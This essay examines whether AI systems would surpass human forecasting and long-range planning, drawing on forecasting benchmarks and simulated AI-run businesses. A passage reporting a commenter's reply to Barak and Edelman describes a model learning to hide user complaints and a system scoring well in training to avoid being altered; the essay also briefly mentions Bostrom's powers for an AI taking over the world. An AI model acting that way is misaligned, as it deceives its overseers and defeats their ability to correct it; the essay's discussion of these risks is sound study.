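# Whether machine minds would surpass human foresight and long-range planning, and whether hardware growth would carry over to them

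## The two claims and the terms they use

Since the early 1960s, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued that machines could outdo people at intellectual work in general. Two narrower claims often accompany that idea. The first is that an advanced machine mind would foresee events and plan toward distant goals better than people can. The second is that growth in computing hardware would produce matching growth in those abilities. An advanced machine mind here means an artificial system able to do general intellectual work, which includes today's AI models and more capable successors.

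"Hardware growth" can refer to several quantities. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers on data until it performs well. These quantities can change independently. Even if chips stopped improving, a company could double the training compute of its next model by buying twice as many chips or running the same ones for twice as long.

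Either claim could be true without the other. If transistor counts stopped growing this year, researchers could still find ways to get the same performance from less computation, or let a trained model work longer on each question, and a machine mind might surpass the best human planners on existing chips. The Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to the risks of AI, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem needing new insight, and it took the possibility of superhuman machines seriously. Conversely, if transistor counts kept doubling for thirty years, all the added computation might go into sharper video and faster copies of systems that plan badly.

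### Where the claims came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and one that matched the baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought such machines could make "useful political and economic suggestions", which is about the closest the essay comes to discussing long-range planning. He gave hardware a modest role, crediting recent progress to better computers and better programming, "especially the latter". His guess for the date was 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

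His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later authors kept returning to this definition, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes it as the source of the best-known version of the argument. Forecasting and planning are intellectual activities, so the first claim follows from the definition, but the definition gives no reason to think that anyone can build such a machine.

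Natural selection in effect tests every adaptation by trying it out on the world, wrote Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). People can instead run "what if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap between itself and people as wide as the one between people and other animals. This argument is about foresight in particular, since a what-if forecasts the result of a possible action.

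The same paper linked the two claims. Vinge based his dates largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also saw that the link might not hold, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would gain any human insight. And if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, he thought, the hardware curves would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that ever more complex chips require. The world would have very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up". In that scenario the lack of machine intelligence stops hardware growth, the reverse of the usual account. The claims are logically independent, but in practice progress in either hardware or machine intelligence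 may advance the other. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge relied less on the trend, needing exponential growth to continue only long enough to create humanity's successors.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and he estimated how fast a machine would have to be to match a person. He began with the retina, which makes about ten million detections of edges and motion each second. Robot-vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

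A year or so later, Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* linked processor speeds to abilities. Robots with five million MIPS would learn from mental rehearsal, in simulations that cover physical objects, customs and other people's goals, and robots with 100 million MIPS would abstract and generalise. This is almost exactly the second claim, because it ties the rehearsal of possible futures to a stated processor speed. Moravec called it an assumption that greater computing power would eventually lead to human-level ability. He said it would count against this assumption if robots still lacked particular animal or human skills after their computers had matched the whole brain.

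In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his teacher John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already sufficient. McCarthy joked that the field instead lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins. The memoir also shows how uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power were. Moravec's figure rose from one trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. If computing power grows exponentially, this hundredfold increase delays the forecast by fewer than seven doublings.

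The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on the same feature of exponentials. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's number, and still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He thought transistor counts were too narrow a measure and preferred computing speed per unit cost, a form of price-performance, because it also reflects clever design at every level above the transistor. He called the required computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and thought the software mattered even more. His preferred way to get the software was to scan the brain and copy its design, using scanners that he expected to improve exponentially too.

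In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. One is strategizing, the use of long-range planning to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. The others are intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine could fall far short of that and still plan better than any single person, or forecast better than superforecasters, people whom scored contests have shown to be among the most accurate forecasters of world events. Anyone who makes the first claim should specify which comparison they mean.

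*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book, one of which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. If intelligence means that, the claim that a more intelligent machine would predict and plan better is true by definition and therefore uninformative, much as with Good's ultraintelligent machine. The open questions are whether people can build such a machine and how much headroom there is, meaning the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

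Critics have mostly questioned the headroom. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading guide, questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, grant that future AI could reason better than people, but doubt that it would have much advantage in long-range strategy, because the real world is too chaotic for very elaborate plans to work.

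### Forecasting, planning and execution

"Foresight" and "planning" blur easily, so it helps to take a case. A company wants to have a battery factory open in five years.

Forecasting is estimating how likely an event is. The company's analysts might put a 70% chance on the regional government granting a permit within eighteen months, and a 40% chance on the price of lithium falling by a third. Planning is choosing the steps, such as which site to buy, what to do if the government refuses the permit, and whether to order machines with a two-year delivery time before or after the permit arrives. Execution is carrying out the steps without a fatal error. Somebody has to file the application before the deadline, notice that the supplier shipped the wrong furnace, and keep catching problems like that for five years.

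Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at the others. A good forecaster may correctly tell the company that it has a 20% chance of opening on time, yet have no idea how to raise that chance. A planner who forecasts poorly may still succeed by leaving slack in the schedule and keeping a second site in reserve, because the plan doesn't depend on an accurate forecast. Even the best plan fails if the contractor pours the foundations in the wrong place. The hardware claim therefore also needs a separate argument for each skill. Extra computation might let a machine search through many more possible schedules without improving a forecast that depends on a minister's private intentions.

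Planning relies on forecasts of what would happen if the company did one thing rather than another. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event given that another happens, may not tell the planner this. For example, factories whose owners pay for a second opinion on the design might open late more often than the rest because owners seek second opinions once a project is already in trouble. A forecaster who gave a high probability of delay, given a second opinion, would be accurate, but a company that cancelled its own review for that reason would be making a mistake.

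Forecasting is also easier to test than long-range planning. Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence before trying it. A forecaster can answer hundreds of short-range questions in a year and get a score on each. The factory plan can be judged only once, after five years, and the result depends partly on luck. Nobody ever finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. This helps explain why the most exact measurements are of forecasting.

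### How to score a forecast

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and that one of the main difficulties was agreeing on a scale of goodness. The score that now bears his name is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For *n* forecasts with probabilities *p* and outcomes *x*:

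Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*p* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

Squaring the gap has a useful consequence: forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. Take ten events of which eight happen. A forecaster who said 80% each time averages 0.16. Bolder forecasts of 100% would have averaged 0.20, and so would timid ones of 60%. In general, if events of some kind happen with frequency *q* and the forecaster always says *p*, the expected score is

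*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero when the stated probability equals the true frequency. The second does not depend on the probability the forecaster states, and shrinks only with information that separates the events that will happen from those that will not. Irreducible error is the error that remains when no such information is available, and no forecaster can remove it.

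Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration matters a great deal to anyone who has to act on the forecasts, but it is easy to achieve without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.09. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of training slides from Environment Canada, treats accuracy, skill and reliability (the meteorologists' word for calibration) as separate topics, each with its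 own tool. Skill here means improvement over a simple reference forecast. Measured against the constant 30% forecast, the second forecaster's error is 57% lower.

Raw scores from different sets of questions are almost useless for judging who forecasts better. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, anyone who says "2%" every morning scores about 0.02 without knowing anything about weather. A gifted forecaster in a town where it rains on half of days might manage only 0.15. World events also vary in difficulty: "Will this government fall by Friday?" is usually an easy no, while a close election is hard for everybody to predict. A fair comparison between a person and a machine therefore requires both to answer the same questions on the same dates, since an election is easier to forecast on its eve than in the spring before.

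The second claim is hard to state precisely because it needs a measure of foresight that can keep growing as transistor counts double. The Brier score is unsuitable because it cannot fall below zero, and irreducible error usually stops it well above that. One candidate is the longest forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, that a forecaster can manage at a fixed level of accuracy. For planning and execution, the measure might be the length of task that a system can finish. Thorstad raises the same difficulty about intelligence as a whole. The transistor count of the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad asks anyone who thinks intelligence grew in proportion to explain in what sense computers are now 33 million times more intelligent.

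## Why a machine mind might foresee and plan better than people

The case for expecting superior foresight from a machine mind rests on four premises:

1. Limits of speed, memory and attention, along with bias, hold human foresight back.
2. Machines can be free of these limits.
3. The world leaves enough headroom for this freedom to matter.
4. Better foresight yields better plans, and more power to carry them out.

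The argument needs all of its premises. If people already forecast the fate of companies and governments about as well as possible, a machine with perfect memory and no biases would do no better. And a brilliant forecaster with no money, staff or allies can't do much about what it foresees.

### Where machines could escape human limits

The simplest advantage is that a machine can read more than a person. A person researching a forecast reads some dozens of pages, in the languages they know, before having to answer. In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster estimates that a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, can do a week of the forecaster's research and analysis in half an hour. For one contest question, a system from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's PDFs. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters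 for news of the Pope's travel. The forecaster works with Preseen, which is a reason to discount this account a little, but few human contestants would read Amharic PDFs for a single question.

Speed also lets a machine use a more careful method. Suppose the question is whether a coalition government will fall within six months. The careful approach starts from a base rate, the frequency of such events in comparable past cases. A forecaster has to list the coalition governments of similar countries, count how many fell within six months, and adjust for whatever is unusual about this one. That could take days, so most people go by how bad the news sounds, which makes dramatic events seem likelier than they are. A machine can do the count quickly and repeat it for each sub-question, such as how often junior partners walk out over a budget. Telling the Future once held that language models would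 suffer badly from lacking the feel for events that people get from living, but it now holds that forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do.

A machine can also answer the same question many times and average the answers. Call the best probability available on the evidence *q*. Each attempt misses *q* for two reasons: a bias *b* that all the attempts share, and random noise, with standard deviation *s*, that differs from one attempt to the next. For the average of *n* independent attempts, the expected squared distance from *q* is

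*b*² + *s*²/*n*

A forecaster can reduce the part of the Brier score that comes from the gap between the forecast and the true probability. With a bias of 5 percentage points and noise of 15, this part is 0.025 on average for one attempt, about 0.005 for the average of ten independent attempts, and 0.0025 for the average of a thousand, nearly all of it from bias. One person can hardly make independent attempts, because they remember their first answer when they give the second. A group of people can, and since different people have different biases, averaging their forecasts also cancels some of the bias, so ten varied people may beat a thousand runs of one model.

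The advantage that matters most for planning is that a machine mind can be copied. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine mind) quotes a description of "powerful AI" in which the hardware that trained a model could run millions of copies of it. Each would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world might respond too slowly for them to use all of it. A firm could put a copy of a superb model in every meeting, whereas a superb human analyst can attend only one at a time. Whatever engineers train into the model reaches all the copies at once, but this includes any blind spots, so copies that share a mistaken view of the housing market won't correct one another.

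The last advantage is practice. People learn to forecast by making forecasts and seeing what happens, which is slow because a one-year question takes a year to resolve. Old questions are of little use to them because they already know the outcomes. A model whose training text stops at the end of 2023 has no information about 2024, so researchers can give it documents from before each event of that year, ask for a probability, score the answer and adjust the model. They can also clear its working memory and repeat the question to see whether a different method does better. When used to test skill, forecasting past events using only information from before they happened is called backtesting. When used for training, the same process could fit thousands of years' worth of one-year questions into a few days.

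Using past events to train and test a model's forecasting has drawbacks. A web page edited after an event can reveal the outcome. Once a model has trained on the outcomes, researchers have to return to an earlier saved version for a clean test. Ten thousand questions about 2024 also teach a model much less than ten thousand independent cases would, because they share the same elections and wars. To practice ten-year forecasts, a model would have to know nothing of the past ten years, which rules out much of the text that current models learn from.

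Machines also have limits. According to Telling the Future, AI forecasters cannot open some web pages that people can, sometimes misapply probability or trust their reasoning too much, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Their memory can also be worse than a person's. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each ran a simulated start-up for a year. About a third of the clients offered good pay, but their work grew after the model accepted it until the deadline was almost impossible to meet. A model could see only its last 20 turns and a notepad that it kept itself, so one that failed to write down the bad clients would work for them again. Failure to spot these clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies, and use of the notepad was the best predictor of success. Only three models consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. The benchmark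 imposed the 20-turn limit, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model could remember. But it suggests that storage helps a system little if the system fails to notice what it should store.

### From foresight to plans and power

Telling the Future points out that people making decisions need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. They also need to compare many alternatives, and convening human forecasters for each one is usually too slow and expensive. A machine could answer five hundred follow-up questions in a morning, so it might improve plans even if each forecast were no more accurate than a superforecaster's.

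Planning still requires more than forecasting. Gupta, in *From Prediction to Action*, notes that economically valuable work takes a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Predicting the price of lithium doesn't change it, but acting on the prediction by buying a third of the supply does. A planner therefore has to forecast the effects of the plan itself, including how rivals who notice it will respond.

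Better planning is supposed to lead to power because successful plans bring in money, which buys staff, computers and influence that make more ambitious plans possible. This step depends on other people, since customers have to buy and an owner has to let the machine spend the proceeds.

### Barak and Edelman's objection

Barak and Edelman make the fullest case against the argument in a 2022 essay. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI able to pursue strategies over years.

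They divide goals into short-term ones, whose results people can soon judge, and long-term ones. Winning a chess game and picking stocks to hold for a week are short-term goals. Raising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, and it also involves many other people. An AI with only short-term goals can still be very capable, and might drive cars or trade shares.

Barak and Edelman argue that extra information processing should help less with long-term goals because of how forecast error grows. Error rises with the forecast horizon until it levels off at the error of some simple rule, such as guessing the long-run average. In their main example, weather, a large simulation easily beats the simple rule a few days ahead, but its advantage fades as the horizon lengthens. They expect economies and politics to behave similarly because these systems are chaotic in the loose sense that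 small unknown differences grow into large ones. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to work on questions that fall between those that rules of thumb can settle and those on which nobody beats chance. A machine would have a real advantage on these questions but only a small one on others. However, the essay's error curve is only a sketch. The argument depends on where the curve flattens for the decisions that matter, which they don't estimate.

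Barak and Edelman use human leaders as evidence. On the Swedish army's cognitive entrance tests, men who later became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future mayors about 0.6, compared with 1.2 for future doctors and 1.0 for future economists. Yet those chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. If fast information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, around three standard deviations above average.

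An AI with long-term goals would compete against people who have short-term AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a firm. An "AI adviser" simulates the effects of a decision and explains the benefit in terms that people can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An "AI CEO" follows a strategy whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and counter-moves, so the board has to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies succeed in the real world, and they doubt that sensible boards would accept them. People can also check far more than they can discover. Undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, which took generations of scientists to find, so a person might understand a good plan that only a machine could have devised.

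The remaining part of the essay concerns training. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a long task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It reaches the end of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and the end of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mainly on short tasks. Learning on the job would add little, because a worker takes in roughly 2 million tokens (pieces of words) a year and they assume about a trillion for training. That comes to half a million years of a worker's reading. (The essay gives 5 million, apparently a slip.)

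### Replies to the essay

One commenter on the essay objected that it proves too much, since it implies that people are already close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy. The head of Amazon can perhaps read 1,000 pages of reports a day, which other people have condensed from far more records. A machine could read the records directly, which the commenter guessed would give it some 30 million times as much information. If the chief executive relies on short-term AI to digest the records, then either a slow human reader still makes the final choice, or the tools in effect determine the strategy and so amount to a long-term AI. I think this is the most damaging reply to the idea that people with tools would keep pace, and a footnote in the essay gives it some support. Teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman know of no major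 tournament for such teams since the programs became much stronger, presumably because the people no longer helped.

A second group of replies concerned chaos, in which small errors swamp a forecast. This happens in systems that keep returning to the same range of states, such as weather. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries without settling into such a range, so someone who steers their growth may still gain over long periods. Barak answered that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such trends and that the rest is noise. That may be true for someone who only extrapolates the trend, but it is less convincing for an inventor or investor whose actions help to set it.

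Other readers pointed out that in a conflict the size of the advantage matters less than who has it. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win because of it, even though neither can forecast a month ahead. Another reader suggested that long-term AI might be only slightly better, with an improvement equal to what 50% more computing power would give, and that almost everyone would still adopt it.

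The argument from the Swedish scores held up worst. Boards choose chief executives for experience, charisma and connections as well as ability, and selecting for several traits at once lowers the average on each, even if all of them help. The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms of 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest, as one would expect if ability mattered. And comparisons among people cannot show what a mind far outside the human range would do. Edelman conceded that this argument might be the weakest point in the essay, but added that short-term AI might supply whatever a cleverer chief executive would have contributed.

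The main reply about training was that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Language models learn to predict the next word, and in the process pick up a fair amount about how companies fail and wars end. A little more training could teach them to apply that knowledge to distant goals. Much long-range planning may consist of ordinary short pieces of reasoning about a distant date, in which case systems don't need to be trained on ten-year tasks. It is less clear that forming new concepts, or coming to understand a field deeply, can be divided into short steps.

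The same commenter argued that training can favour systems with long-term goals even if developers never want them. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for drawing few complaints in the first hour after release. This rewards good software, but also software that hides complaints. Months later the company discovers the missing complaints, marks those cases as failures and trains on them. The system may learn to stop hiding complaints, or it may learn to hide them permanently, which requires taking account of events months away. A system that already had some distant goal would also have a reason to score well in training, because developers would alter it if it scored poorly. The commenter roughly guessed a 40% chance of serious trouble from the first process and 25% from the second. Barak and Edelman had argued that takeover would require nearly every powerful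 system to develop much the same goal. This disagreement is about machines' goals. The commenter noted that both processes could occur in systems that plan worse than people do, so neither supports the claim that machines would plan better.

### Two companies over ten years

Barak and Edelman propose a contest much like one between two companies founded on the same day with the same money, one run by a machine mind and the other by a team of people with short-term AI tools.

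Neither the machine nor the human team is likely to know what its market will look like in year ten, but neither needs to, because a ten-year plan is mostly a series of shorter decisions that managers revise as they go. Suppose the machine forecasts no more than three months ahead, but its better forecasts leave its company 1% larger each quarter than the human team's decisions would have. After forty quarters the company is 49% larger, since 1.01⁴⁰ is about 1.49, so the machine has gained a large long-term advantage without long-term foresight. But short-term AI is good at three-month forecasts, so a human team that follows its tools' advice could recover most of the 1%. The rest depends on how much the company loses while people read, discuss and approve that advice.

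Mistakes compound too. If the machine makes a ruinous error in 1% of quarters and the human team makes none, the machine's company has about a one-in-three chance of failing within the decade, which on average cancels the whole gain.

AI models running simulated companies have made large profits, but they have also gone bankrupt. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, gave sixteen models $1 million each to run a software company for 500 simulated days. The models set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers, while competitors improved and customers' tastes changed. Each model had three runs. Claude Fable 5 had the best single result, $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Only one other model finished any run with more than its initial $1 million.

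A simple program with fixed prices, which concentrated on a few groups of customers, made $15.8 million. The models had to learn the market as they went, whereas Chen and colleagues searched through many versions of the program's rules and reported the best. They also loosely estimated that a company could make up to $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the program made. This simulated market therefore leaves a great deal of room for improvement, but a simulation's designers decide how much there is, and the result doesn't show how human managers would have done.

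The experiment offers some support for the link between foresight and planning. Each week the models forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the opening weeks Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the three models that made money, had much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt in every run. But this compares only five models, and better forecasting could easily be a by-product of general ability. The task was also hard over a shorter period. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more than its starting cash.

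Real businesses run by AI have had a shorter trial. Andon Labs, which puts AI systems in charge of shops, reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that its systems handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular human help. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the company started with a vending machine at the AI firm Anthropic and moved on to shops and cafés within about a year. One of these is a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, which an AI called Luna runs on a budget of $100,000. The shop had lost about $13,000 when Accounting Today published *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Backlund, one of Andon's founders, says in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do each shopkeeping task individually, but that turning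 a profit may take "something more strategic".

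## Forecasting events within a year: machines against the best human forecasters

Forecasting contests give a cleaner comparison than shops do. In mid-2025 a team of top human forecasters still beat the best AI forecasters easily. By late 2026 people and AI were about equally accurate on events up to a few months away. People were slightly ahead in the latest direct contest, but luck could easily explain the margin.

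### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster usually consists of ordinary language models and a scaffold, the program around them that gives them tools, searches, sub-tasks and several attempts. Suppose someone asks in mid-October 2025 whether Nigeria's university lecturers will begin a new nationwide strike, lasting at least a week, before the end of December. The scaffold has a model break this into sub-questions, such as how far the pay talks have got and how often the union's warning strikes have led to longer ones. The model writes search queries for each, and the scaffold fetches articles and discards those that are out of date or irrelevant. Several models read the remaining articles, and each estimates a probability. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a single probability. The British start-up Cassi uses roughly this sequence, according to the Forecasting Research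 Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Some systems are much simpler, such as the bots run by Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. These bots use a news summary and a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot runs the model five times and submits a combination of the answers.

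*AIA Forecaster* (2025), by Alur, Stadie and colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater, measures how much extra steps improve on a single agent's forecast. In their system, ten agents, which are models that choose their own searches, research each question separately. On 498 questions, a single agent's forecast had a Brier score of 0.118, and averaging ten forecasts improved the score to 0.114. Having another model read the ten answers and give its own estimate was worse than averaging (0.117), because that model gave too much weight to outliers. The score improved to 0.1125 when the extra model instead listed the points on which the agents disagreed, searched for the facts, and overrode the average only when it was confident.

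The last step corrects for excessive caution. Language models tend to say something like 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Alur and colleagues therefore push each probability *p* away from 50%, using a standard correction called Platt scaling:

log(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = √3 × log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The correction turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse, so it helps only a system that is usually on the right side. With the correction, the full system scored 0.1076.

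Search matters most when the news is recent. Alur and colleagues also ran the system on live betting questions, 64 of which had closed when they checked. It scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it (lower is better). The score without search is much worse than the system would have got by answering 50% every time.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a May review of Metaculus's research, found that the whole scaffold added 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. It compared the five best bots in a fall 2025 contest with the same kind of model given a plain prompt. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put general models about six months behind the specialised systems in November.

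### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar forecasting sites. Dataset questions suit machines because answering them well largely means looking up how a series has behaved before. Market questions more often call for judgement about one-off events. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the systems submit their forecasts.

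In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, because its tests could not rule out equal accuracy. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. "Parity" here therefore means that the tests did not detect a difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

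Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, according to a preliminary leaderboard.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the human forecasts date from 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions that July, whereas the AI systems answer new questions in every round. To compare them, the institute must adjust for the difficulty of the questions. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's score on the same question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found from the published data that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, which gave the superforecasters an advantage of 0.0173. Cassi's advantage over the market on the questions it answered was 0.0220.

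Those two advantages differ by less than 0.005, and the human figure comes from 57 questions, because the other 33 market questions the superforecasters answered had not yet resolved. The method also assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because bots now trade in these markets, the method understates the newer systems' skill. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

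Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has published two criticisms. In April, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the highest-scoring AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where 100 is perfect foresight. By August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and the AI system Cassi scored 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell although their forecasts had not changed, because the index also depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable.

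After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argued that the institute had tested superforecasters under poor conditions. They had many questions and little chance to revise their forecasts, and they worked mostly alone, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment also doubted that all of the market questions tested judgement about new situations. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

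These are fair points, though the company has an interest in the answer. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued the opposite, that comparing the human score with a single AI model favours the humans. The human score is the median of several superforecasters' answers, and a group's median is usually more accurate than any one member. This objection was stronger when most entrants were single models, and it applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

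### Do the machines just copy the market?

On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, so a model can easily score well by repeating it. Good Judgment pointed to a finding by ForecastBench's own team that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. On 26 of 122 questions, GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price.

Dominus found that in some anonymous submissions near the top of the leaderboard, between 40% and 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. This doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster will often agree with a good market, but a high rank on market questions may be weak evidence of a system's own ability. ForecastBench's basic models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 on the index without the market price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% scores 50, and submitting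 the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

A better test is whether an entrant improves on the market. Dominus ran it for 527 entrants and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entrants will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, which would be significant without the correction. Dominus argues that it is reasonable to judge these two without it, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began.

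Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that entrants were shown, but the test used the price ten days later, on the day forecasts were due. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 on questions where both were available, so Cassi and the superforecasters would do better still against the earlier price. The 442 failures include many basic models, which makes them poor evidence about the best systems.

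The superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

Alur and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a machine can forecast without relying on market prices. They blocked their system from the largest betting sites and tested it on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where it scored 0.085 and the market price scored 0.096. On the 64 live questions, again without access to prices, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but that difference is too small to be sure of with so few questions.

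The system did worse against busier markets. Alur and colleagues collected 322 questions on politics, economics and technology from a prediction market, leaving out those with little trading, and had the system forecast each on five dates. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. But a blend of two-thirds market price and one-third system forecast scored 0.106, better than either. The system's forecasts therefore contained some information that the market price did not, even though they were less accurate.

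Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster matched the market by relying heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but when the event happens, a 92% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0064, only slightly worse than the perfect score of 0. It would take many such meetings to establish that people are better at judging when the market is wrong.

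### Contests with current human forecasters

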